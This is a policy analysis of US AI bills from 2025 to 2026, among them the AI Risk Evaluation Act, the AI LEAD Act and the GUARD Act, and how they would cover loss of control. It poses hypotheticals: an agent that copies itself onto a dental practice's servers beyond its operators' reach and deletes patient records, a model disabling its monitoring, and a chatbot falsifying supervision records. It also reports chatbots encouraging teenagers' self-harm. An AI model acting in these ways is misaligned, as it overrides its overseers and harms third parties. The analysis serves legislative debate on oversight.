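*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) gives the personal views of a writer on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger of superintelligence. It supports the bill but argues that its requirements should apply earlier in development. It objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally, so the government would not know what companies were building until release. It warns that a superintelligence could threaten everyone before then.

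S. 2938 covers a developer once it has taken steps to begin a training run, and the developer must give the Secretary information on request whether or not it plans to release anything. The Secretary could ask for the training data and architecture of a model that existed only in the company's own data centre. A company that refused would face the daily fine.

Most of the complaint still holds, however. The duty applies only when the Secretary makes a request, and the Secretary cannot ask about a training run without knowing it exists. No clause requires a developer to announce a run or to report what the model did during it. The Secretary may not even be able to ask at that stage. The Act defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which a new run has not yet reached, although the reference to starting a run suggests that the drafters meant to include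 it. A company that built a model only for its own researchers might also argue that the model was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

The ban on deployment is narrower still, because it covers only releasing, selling or providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company that took part in the program could run thousands of copies of its model internally to write code and design successor models, whatever the tests had found. A company that refused could also keep using its model internally, but would face a penalty of $1 million a day. A model that escaped from either company's servers would not count as deployed, because the bill treats deployment as an act of the developer.

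This is a serious gap in a bill about loss of control, since a system can escape its developer's control without having any customers. It matters less for the bill's other concerns. For example, a foreign army can't buy access to a model until the company releases it, although spies could steal it earlier.

### What the Department of Energy must do

Most of the bill consists of instructions to the government. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector, which is true of the number of clauses, although only companies can incur the fine. The programme would have eight activities:

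1. Offer standardised and classified testing, to collect data on how likely each advanced system is to be involved in an adverse incident.
2. Test systems against attacks at least as good as real-world jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), using teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies.
3. Arrange independent and blind assessments where feasible.
4. Give each participant a formal report on the risks found.
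5. Recommend containment protocols, contingency plans and other ways to reduce those risks.
6. Use the data to help develop standards and regulatory options.
7. Help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence.
8. Propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

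The last item, on state ownership of AI companies, attracted the most attention. The Secretary would only write down options, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over any company. Still, two senators, one of them a conservative Republican, had put state ownership into a bill as a possibility for officials to study.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. It must analyse the test results, including any signs of scheming, self-replication or AI that automates its own development. It must also recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The senators' 2023 framework had proposed licensing directly, while this bill has the Secretary study it. The plan must outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, propose rules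 that can adapt as algorithms improve, and suggest whether a new office or agency is needed. It must assess whether the tested systems could exceed human oversight, damage competition and civil liberties, or threaten humanity's existence, and offer options for addressing any risks that appear imminent. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

If the programme opened on day 90, the department would have only 270 days to test the most advanced models in the world and design a permanent regulator for them. Coyle (2025), in *S 2938 Introduced*, pointed out that it would have to do so without extra money. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no clause on what would then happen to the duty to take part or the ban that depends on it, but presumably both would lapse.

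### Sorting the clauses

The table sorts 24 provisions by the harm that triggers them. The four obligations are the duty to take part, the duty to hand over materials, the ban and the fine. The table does not count the seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario separately because they all describe one kind of incident.

| Part of the bill | Frontier misalignment | Misuse and security | Jobs and economy | Several categories at once |
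|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of adverse incident | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four obligations on developers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight programme activities | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Six required parts of the 360-day plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

The act has no provisions on company misconduct, content or minors, which is remarkable for a Hawley bill. A developer's duties do not depend on whether it lied, what its chatbot wrote or how old its users are.

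Only four provisions concern misalignment alone: two of the six kinds of incident and the two activities on superintelligence. The 16 in the last column also cover other dangers. The duty to hand over weights, for example, exists so that the department can test for every kind of incident on the list. Some of the sorting is debatable. The infrastructure clause could go in the last column, since a misaligned model could trigger it too, but the general picture would be the same.

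The Act goes beyond speeches about loss of control by imposing a penalty, but the penalty enforces a duty to be examined, not a duty to keep models under control. A company that controlled its model poorly and told the department so would not owe the penalty.

### How the sponsors described it

Hawley and Blumenthal put more about loss of control into the bill than into their publicity for it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, describes a programme to track concerns about "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections". Hawley's statement repeats those three, and Blumenthal's refers to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Between them, the statements touch on weaponisation, infrastructure and the economic clause, but neither mentions loss of control, scheming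 or superintelligence.

The bill opens with a non-binding "sense of Congress" that lists risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and markets. It does not mention loss of control, though it does refer to AI advancing towards human-level ability in virtually all domains.

The sponsors were open about the subject. A memo they gave Axios cited "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries" as examples of what the programme would study. The rest was in the bill, and the trade site MeriTalk listed most of the seven behaviours in its report. But the sponsors wrote the memo for technology policy reporters and addressed their statements to the public. According to Reason, Hawley wrote on X that Congress could not let American jobs take a back seat to AI. In 2026 he defended the bill in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development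 deemed too dangerous* as "pretty modest" and as a way to track national security risks.

The senators most likely thought jobs and national security would win more support than a warning about AI systems that deceive their developers. The drawback may be that a senator deciding whether to co-sponsor the bill would have heard that it protects workers, who feature in only one of its six kinds of incident. The argument for making companies hand over their model weights rests mainly on the dangers the sponsors left out.

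### Arguments for and against

Supporters most valued the information the bill would give the government. The MIRI writer was pleased that this would include essentially everything about the most advanced systems before the public could use them, and that the tests concentrated on the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. The writer also saw the reference to nationalisation as a welcome sign that the drafters took superintelligence seriously, and thought the 360-day plan would force Congress to pay attention.

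That last hope may be too optimistic, because Congress ignores many of the reports it receives and the bill does not require a vote on this one. The writer conceded that the law alone would not prevent the premature development of superintelligence, and wanted the plan to cover other countries too, since a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, made a simpler argument based on the companies' own ambitions. In remarks quoted by MacKenzie, he argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could supersede human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. A sceptic about superintelligence can accept this argument, because it puts the burden on companies that tell investors one thing and legislators another. But it supports testing in general and does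 not show that this bill's version would work.

Reason criticised the bill together with another Hawley proposal. It mostly argued that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products that they could otherwise spend on keeping America ahead. It also said Hawley was exaggerating the danger to jobs, and it called the nationalisation clause ominous.

The criticism about jobs may well be right, but it would leave most of the bill intact, since only one kind of incident concerns labour markets. Hawley had invited it by emphasising jobs when he promoted the bill. The cost argument is weaker against S. 2938 than against a licensing law, because a developer that already tests its models would mainly have to hand over files, and a bad test result could not keep its product off the market. The ban would also apply to foreign companies that sold covered models in the United States,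 although it would be hard to enforce, and American law could not slow a rival's work abroad.

Coyle, who writes about the regulation of chemical plants, raised a better objection. The bill gives the department no regulatory power over AI developers, but he thought that compulsory disclosure backed by a fine amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme" and was certain to grow into a real one. He also noted that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what it received, on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act exempts trade secrets and classified material, so an outsider would be unlikely to obtain a model's weights through such a request. A company might still want more protection, particularly because copies of the weights would be worth stealing. The same objection applies to Blackburn's draft.

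Coyle and the MIRI writer agree that the bill would probably lead to federal control of frontier AI, but they disagree about whether that is desirable. The MIRI writer wants the bill to set a precedent for placing burdens on AI development and to begin government oversight. Someone who opposes federal control has good reason to oppose even a bill that sets no standard.

### In committee

S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Neither sponsor sits on that committee, which contributed to the delay that followed. Blackburn, a committee member, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her position as a subcommittee chair might be enough to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

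In June 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill's referral to committee as its latest action. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have co-sponsored it. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote, citing recent attacks by rogue AI agents, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Two weeks later *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider negotiations had stalled and that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

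In early December 2026 S. 2938 had still not become law, and only weeks remained before the 119th Congress ended.

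## September 2025 to mid-2026: the bills on liability, jobs and chatbots for minors

On 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, Hawley also joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, in introducing a bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. Within six weeks he introduced two more bills, one on chatbots for minors and one on layoffs. Of these three bills, the liability bill comes closest to covering a loss of control, and the chatbot bill has gone furthest in Congress.

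### The AI LEAD Act's four grounds for suing

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a 2025 US Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so defective systems would face much the same liability rules as other defective products. Its definition of an AI system has no compute threshold and covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including spam filters as well as frontier models.

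A person who has suffered harm could win against a developer on any of four grounds:

1. Defective design: the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. Failure to warn: the developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. Breach of express warranty: the system did not live up to a specific statement or promise that the developer made about it.
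4. Unreasonably dangerous product: the system was defective when the developer sold or distributed it, and dangerous even in uses or misuses that people could reasonably foresee.

The fourth ground is strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay even if it had taken every possible precaution. Harm includes injury, death, property damage, and loss of money or reputation. It also includes emotional distress and the "distortion of a person's behavior", if a reasonable person would find it highly offensive.

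If a health chatbot told a diabetic man to take ten times his proper dose of insulin, he could sue for defective design. He would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as a filter that sends all questions about doses to a pharmacist, would have reduced the risk. He would not have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The court could also infer a defect without proof of a specific fault if accidents of that kind ordinarily come from defects. This would help plaintiffs a great deal in AI cases, since even the developer may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

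A product that broke a safety law would automatically count as defective for the risks that law addresses. A product that obeyed the law could still be defective. If Congress passed both this bill and S. 2938, a developer that released a model without taking part in the Department of Energy's testing programme would have broken a safety law, and its victims could cite the breach. If the developer had taken part, they would have no such breach to cite, even if the model had done badly in the tests.

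The US attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to limit these rights unreasonably or to rule out a particular court. Durbin and Hawley returned to that problem in November 2026 with a separate bill against forced arbitration in cases of children harmed online. The law professor Myriam Gilles told Hawley's subcommittee that new rights to sue do no good if companies can move the cases into private arbitration (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

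The bill would hold deployers, the businesses and people who merely use an AI system, liable as developers only if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer has gone bankrupt or is beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place.

Two of the bill's rules favour minors. A developer would not have to warn users about an open and obvious danger, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18. The four-year limit for filing a suit would start only when a child turned 18, so someone harmed at 12 could sue until the age of 22.

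The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, which could help parents whose children have already died. Applying the law retroactively raises concerns about due process and fairness, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

The sponsors presented the bill as light regulation. Their one-page summary, on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, stresses that the bill does not prescribe how companies develop their systems and only gives them an incentive to build safe ones. *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the committee's announcement, quotes supporters including the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which spoke of "vulnerable kids". Lawyers who sue companies have an interest in a new right to sue, though that does not make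 it a bad idea.

### Three tests: an escape, a near miss and a catastrophe

The AI LEAD Act does not mention loss of control. Whether it could still cover one depends on what happened and who got hurt.

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages computer networks. One customer's agent runs short of storage. Without being told to, it copies itself onto a dental practice's servers, where its operators cannot switch it off, and deletes 5,000 patient records to make room.

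The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so the developer could not simply reply that it never designed the agent to break into computers. This is the most useful phrase in the bill for anyone worried about misalignment, because misaligned systems behave in unexpected ways. But the phrase describes the "usual result" of the development process, and the developer might argue that a single escape was not usual.

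If that argument failed, the injured person could propose an alternative design, such as a monitor that halts any agent trying to log in to an outside network. The rule on inferring defects would also help, since software that works properly does not ordinarily break into a dentist's network. The warranty ground might apply too. The bill defines an express warranty to include any material, positive statement about a product, and it does not require the victim to have relied on the statement. A developer that had advertised its agents as unable to leave a customer's network could therefore owe damages to someone who had never seen the advertisement. A drawback is that cautious lawyers might advise developers to publish less about safety.

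It is less clear who could bring the case. The definition of a claimant includes companies, and the title of the section on developer liability refers to harm to "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. If the practice is a corporation, it may have no claim of its own. An attorney general could sue, but the bill provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". A patient who missed treatment because of the lost records would have a stronger claim than the practice that lost them. This looks like a drafting slip that a committee could easily fix, but it matters because the most likely victim of a runaway agent is probably an organisation with servers.

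The case would be even harder if the agent had escaped from the developer's own laboratory. The definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use, but the victim must prove that the design was unsafe "at the time of sale or distribution", and the fourth ground has the same condition. A company could argue that it never sold or distributed the agent. S. 2938 has a similar weakness because its ban covers only models released outside the developer's custody.

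The second version is a near miss. The agent has copied half of itself to the dentist's servers when an engineer notices and shuts it down, and no records are lost. Nobody could sue, because all four grounds require harm to a claimant. A court could not issue an injunction under the bill either, because that requires a violation, and without harm there is none. The developer would not have to tell anyone or change the agent. S. 2938 handles this case better, at least on paper, because it counts attempted incidents.

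Near misses are the best chance to correct a dangerous system before it does harm, but a liability law does not apply to them unless they lead to an accident. They might then become important evidence, because a developer that had seen an agent try to escape could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. A careful company would fix the fault, but a cynical one might stop keeping records.

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident costing $600 billion, and a safeguard that costs $1 billion would remove the risk. The public should want the company to buy the safeguard, because the expected damage is $6 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $300 million, and on money alone it is better off taking the risk. If the accident happened, the victims would recover at most five cents on the dollar. Economists call this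 the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the possible damage grows, so the threat of lawsuits is weakest against the accidents that AI safety researchers fear most.

The rule on bankrupt developers would help a little. If a large bank was using the agent, victims could sue the bank to the same extent as the developer, so banks would have a reason to check their suppliers' finances and safety records. A small business would face ruinous damages for a fault it did not cause, and its claim against the bankrupt developer would be worthless. If the developer was running the agent itself, victims would have no one else to sue. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold reserves, though either would reduce the problem.

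The grounds on design and dangerous products fall into several trigger categories because they apply to almost any harm an AI system causes, even when the company is honest. They could apply to a released misaligned model that had hurt somebody, though they are not loss-of-control provisions. The warning and warranty grounds mostly concern what a company said or failed to say, so they are closer to company misconduct. These grounds cover attacks by AI agents only when a victim can sue, whereas Hawley's 2026 bill on AI hacking addresses such attacks directly.

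The AI LEAD Act has not advanced since the day Durbin introduced it, when it was referred to the Judiciary Committee (BillTrack50, 2025). The American Institute of Physics (2025) lists two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent as co-sponsors. Durbin retires in January 2027, so the bill would need a new lead Democrat in the next Congress.

### Reporting layoffs

Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 3108, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, on 5 November 2025. The bill (US Senate, 2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI. They would also report how many people they had hired or were retraining because of it, and how many vacant jobs they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the figures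 and decide which private companies also had to report. Hawley, quoted by Warner's office (2025), cited projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, and the bill's figures would help to test such claims. But the bill has no penalty for companies that do not report, and the phrase "substantially due" to AI makes it easy for employers to attribute layoffs to other causes. The bill does not address how AI systems behave. According to wtfvote.us' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), it has not moved since it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

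### The GUARD Act

The deaths of teenagers prompted the third bill. Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandy Furniss testified to senators about what chatbots had done to their children. According to Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14, and Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. The group holds that a chatbot had encouraged each boy to harm himself. Sewell had been using Character.AI, a service built around invented characters, and Adam had been using ChatGPT.

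Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 3062, the GUARD Act, on 28 October 2025. Parents attended the press conference (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, Senator Hawley's office, 2025). When the bill left committee in May 2026, it had 20 sponsors (13 Democrats and seven Republicans), including Blackburn, Durbin and Murphy.

The central rule in the committee's replacement text for the US Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) is a ban on AI companions for anyone under 18. Companies would have to require an account for every companion user and check that the user is an adult. A typed-in date of birth would not be enough, but a company could rely on a government identity document or on age information held by a bank, an app store or the maker of the user's phone. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze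 all existing companion accounts until their owners passed the check. They would also have to repeat the checks periodically.

The disclosure rules apply to all chatbots except simple ones that can discuss only a narrow subject. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot must tell the user that it is an AI system, not a human. The company must program it never to claim to be human. It may not pose as a doctor, lawyer or therapist, and it must regularly advise users to consult a licensed professional.

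The bill would also create two federal crimes. The first would apply to a company that makes a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them sexual material. The second would cover chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence, with no prison term. Breaches of the rules on companions, age checks and disclosure would carry civil penalties of up to $250,000 each. If a court counted each child's account as a separate violation, 1,000 accounts could cost a company $250 million.

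### What the committee changed

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 by 22 votes to 0, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The text it approved was much narrower than the one Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced, but set higher fines.

| Provision | October 2025 text | Committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Gives adaptive, human-like replies and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and also shows lasting affection, or deals with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity |
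| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
| Crime concerning sexual content | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Offering the public a chatbot that does engage minors sexually or shows them sexual material |
| Crime concerning self-harm and violence | Covers users of any age | Covers minors only, and adds homicide |
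| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney general's powers | Subpoenas, and any rules needed to carry out the Act | No subpoena clause, and no rules on AI beyond the Act's own subjects |

The new definition of a companion is the most important change because the age checks and the ban both depend on it. Under the October text, a friendly homework assistant might have counted as a companion, and a teenager could not have used any general chatbot without an account and an age check. Under the committee's text, a companion must simulate a relationship or emotional interaction and have one of the features in the table.

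ChatGPT, the chatbot Adam Raine used, is hard to classify under the new definition of a companion. People use it mainly as a general assistant, and it does not normally present itself as a friend or a character. But if a boy tells it that he is desperate and it consoles him over several weeks, it is dealing with his emotional disclosures, and a court could well decide that it is simulating emotional interaction. A company might argue otherwise, and if it won, its assistant would need no age checks. The disclosure rules and the two crimes would still apply, because neither depends on that definition.

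The committee's version also narrowed the crimes. The October text would have punished a company for developing a chatbot that posed a risk, even if the chatbot never did anything wrong. The committee's version applies only if the company has released the chatbot to the public and the chatbot does what the bill prohibits. It also removed some protection for adults. A chatbot that urged a 30-year-old to kill himself could have led to a prosecution under the October text but not under the committee's.

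### The critics and the sponsors' replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, objected first to the original bill's reach. *The GUARD Act Isn't Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026), which EFF published before the vote, gives the example of a teenager trying to fix a problem with an online order. If the shop used a chatbot, it would have to either build a system to check ages for a trivial conversation or keep the teenager out. The Record reported similar worries about homework help.

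The committee largely met this objection, as EFF acknowledged in *Congress Narrowed The GUARD Act, But Serious Problems Remain* (2026), a post that Techdirt republished. But EFF still thinks the new definition is unclear in borderline cases. Customer service software often responds to a user's frustration with sympathy, and a court might treat that as emotional interaction. The exception for narrow chatbots would cover only software that cannot respond on other subjects, so a shop chatbot that a customer could coax into writing a poem would not qualify.

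EFF still objects to the amended bill on privacy grounds. It points out that millions of Americans have no current government identity document or account with a major bank, and that many others will not want to link their identity to private conversations. The bill limits what data a company may collect, forbids the company to sell or share it, and requires its deletion when it is no longer needed. But the bill also requires companies to repeat the checks, which in EFF's view forces them either to keep sensitive data or to collect it again, and both create risks.

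NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made the same complaint more forcefully. In its letter to the committee on 23 April 2026, NetChoice (2026) called the stored data a "massive honeypot" for criminals and noted that security experts had needed only two minutes to break into the European Union's new age-checking app. Its statement on the day of the vote, *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots*, still described the bill as checking the identity of all users of AI services. That was true of the October text, but the version the committee approved checks only the users of companions. For them, the concern about stolen data is serious, because a leak could connect a person's name to a service they use to talk about their loneliness or sex life.

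NetChoice mainly argues that the bill conflicts with the First Amendment. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects minors' access to violent video games. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court allowed a state to require age checks for pornography, which NetChoice regards as a narrow exception. NetChoice has also won court orders against age-verification laws in Ohio, Arkansas and Louisiana. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also concluded that the original bill conflicts with the First Amendment in *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*.

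The two precedents suggest different outcomes for different parts of the bill. The rules on sexual content resemble the law that survived in 2025. The ban on companions is more vulnerable to challenge, because most conversations with a companion are lawful and the ban depends on the chatbot's manner, such as whether it shows affection. Courts have not settled how much protection a chatbot's words deserve. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage of Megan Garcia's lawsuit, that Character.AI's output was speech.

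Both groups also think parents should decide. EFF imagines a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child, and a family that thinks a companion could help an isolated teenager practise talking to people. The bill has no exception for parental consent, so neither family could lawfully use the service for its child. The sponsors could reply that the parents of the dead teenagers had no real chance to decide, because they did not know what the chatbots were telling their children.

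Blumenthal gave the most direct reply at the markup, in remarks his office published with the announcement *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. He predicted that companies would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to talk about the First Amendment and free enterprise. He told his colleagues to listen to the parents instead, and repeated a question that one parent had asked him and Blackburn: "When are you going to do something to stop young people from dying?" More than 400 parents had written to the committee urging action, according to Tech Oversight Project, and several watched the vote, including Garcia and Adam Raine's mother, Maria.

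This was a strong argument for acting, but it did not address whether the courts would uphold this law. The bill itself contains a better legal reply, a finding that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase judges use when they decide whether a restriction on speech can stand. The committee narrowed the definition, accepted more ways to prove age, and added a clause to keep the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down one part.

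### Whether any clause concerns an AI's own goals

No clause in the three bills depends on an AI system pursuing its own goals or evading oversight, though a few phrases come close. The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system as software that works towards "human- or machine-defined objectives". This allows for objectives set by a machine, but the phrase only helps to identify which software the bill covers. One of the bill's non-binding findings is that AI shifts decisions away from people, "often without direct human oversight". That describes people handing over control, which can also be dangerous, but the bill addresses it only after someone is hurt.

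The GUARD Act provision closest to addressing scheming requires companies to program a chatbot not to "respond deceptively" when a user asks whether it is human. Scheming also involves deception, but the AI deceives its developers or operators rather than its users. The Act would penalise a company whose chatbot claimed to be human, but it would not apply if the chatbot told users the truth and falsified the records its engineers relied on to supervise it.

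The chatbots in the parents' cases may themselves have been misaligned, since their makers presumably did not want them to encourage suicide. If training had taught a model to agree with people and keep them talking, it might agree with a despairing child. That would be a small example of a system learning something its developers did not intend. The GUARD Act could punish the result, but a prosecutor would need to prove only what the chatbot did to minors and what the company knew. The Act would therefore treat harm to minors from a misaligned chatbot the same as harm from an obedient one.

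The committee's text also narrows the attorney general's power to make rules. The October version would have let the attorney general make any rules necessary to carry out the Act. The new version forbids rules on the "development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems outside the Act's existing duties and offences. An attorney general who learned of a chatbot resisting shutdown could not use the GUARD Act to require tests for that behaviour.

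Senators did talk about control at the markup. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* quotes Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, as warning that there was "even less time to do an effective job at reining it in". The bill he voted for that day would restrict companies that sell chatbots to children.

### Where the chatbot bill stood in December 2026

Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported the GUARD Act to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, and it was placed on the calendar as number 406. No other bill in this section has got past referral, though Blackburn later included these bills as titles in a larger draft. *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an undated appeal for the GUARD Act, describes it as awaiting action on the Senate floor, and it appears to have still been waiting in early December 2026.

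The House companion, H.R. 8623, is further behind. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it on the day of the Senate committee's vote. It went to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and BillTrack50's *GUARD Act* (2026) shows no action since. Foushee's announcement, *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), emphasises companion chatbots, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) repeats the broad October text, with age checks for every chatbot and the lower fines. The House and Senate would have to agree on one text before the bill could become law.

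With weeks left in the session, smaller bills had their best chance of passing as part of a large bill that Congress had to pass. Mollenkamp reported on 17 November that a proposed package of amendments to the annual defence bill included another Hawley–Durbin measure, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that had knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. The GUARD Act was not among the measures she listed.

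## December 2025 to mid-2026: Blackburn's omnibus draft

Blackburn combined most of these bills into the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she outlined on 19 December 2025 and published as a 291-page discussion draft on 18 March 2026. It contains nearly all of S. 2938, along with the GUARD Act, the AI LEAD Act, the layoffs bill and other measures on copyright, political bias and electricity costs. The law firm Latham & Watkins called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed. The loss-of-control programme takes up one of its 17 titles and about 11 pages.

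### A rulebook for the president

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for lawsuits against states over their AI laws and for a national standard that Congress could take up, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. That July, Blackburn had led the Senate in rejecting a ban on state AI laws. She offered her Act as a way to give the president the national standard he wanted without "AI amnesty", her phrase for proposals like the ban.

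On the day Blackburn released the draft, she told a Commerce Committee hearing that Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point. A White House spokesperson told Roll Call that officials were having productive talks with legislators, but did not directly address her proposal. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* reported that she had worked on the draft with the White House and expected more negotiation.

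The draft's name, which was part of its pitch, spells TRUMP AMERICA AI and stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across ...". *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, promised to protect the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. Loss of control does not fit this scheme well, because an AI system that nobody could shut down would threaten everyone, not just these four groups.

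### What the March draft left out

The December version had no legislative text. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the summary that Blackburn's office published with the announcement, lists 26 sections. Four of them deal with the most advanced AI models:

- Section 4 would make large developers write and carry out protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would also give developers and their employees a way to report critical safety incidents anonymously.
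- Section 9 is the evaluation programme from S. 2938.
- Section 12 would create a Federal AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It would run unclassified tests and make voluntary agreements with developers.
- Section 14 would have companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board, send the institute annual progress reports.

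The March draft keeps only Section 9 intact. In place of the new institute, one title would write NIST's existing testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law.

The loss of Section 4 matters most. S. 2938 makes developers submit to testing but does not make them act on the results or report incidents. Section 4 would have partly filled both gaps by requiring companies to carry out their own plans for preventing a catastrophe and by letting an engineer who saw a model switch off its monitoring tell the government anonymously. The summary does not define "catastrophic risk", so Section 4 might have covered only dangers such as biological weapons, but loss of control is an obvious candidate for inclusion.

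Section 4 would also have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, such as California's. The March draft drops that override along with the protocols. Its general preemption clause protects "generally applicable" laws, such as negligence law, and Title VI has no clause on state law. The draft would probably leave California's rules for frontier developers in force, although Blackburn was still promising "one federal rulebook". That would help with controlling AI, because California requires developers to report critical safety incidents and Title VI does not.

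### The 17 titles

The table sorts the titles by the harm that triggers them.

| Title | What it would do | Harm that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Make chatbot developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | Several |
| II | Make employers report layoffs and hiring due to AI (the layoffs bill) | Jobs and economy |
| III | Repeal Section 230 after two years | Content |
| IV | Make online platforms protect minors (Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act) | Minors |
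| V | Ban AI companions for minors (the GUARD Act) | Minors |
| VI | Test the most advanced AI systems (S. 2938) | Several, including frontier misalignment |
| VII | Let people sue over defective AI (the AI LEAD Act) | Several |
| VIII | Require audits for political bias | Content |
| IX | Write CAISI into law and fund prizes and test sites | None (research and standards) |
| X | Give researchers shared computing power and data | None (research) |
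| XI | Keep data-centre costs off household electricity bills | Jobs and economy |
| XII | Let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness | Content |
| XIII | Let copyright owners demand records of training data | Company misconduct |
| XIV | Set standards for labelling AI-generated content | Content |
| XV | Declare that unlicensed training on copyrighted work is not fair use | Company misconduct |
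| XVI | Let federal agencies buy only politically neutral language models | Content |
| XVII | Set the start date and the general rule on state laws | None (housekeeping) |

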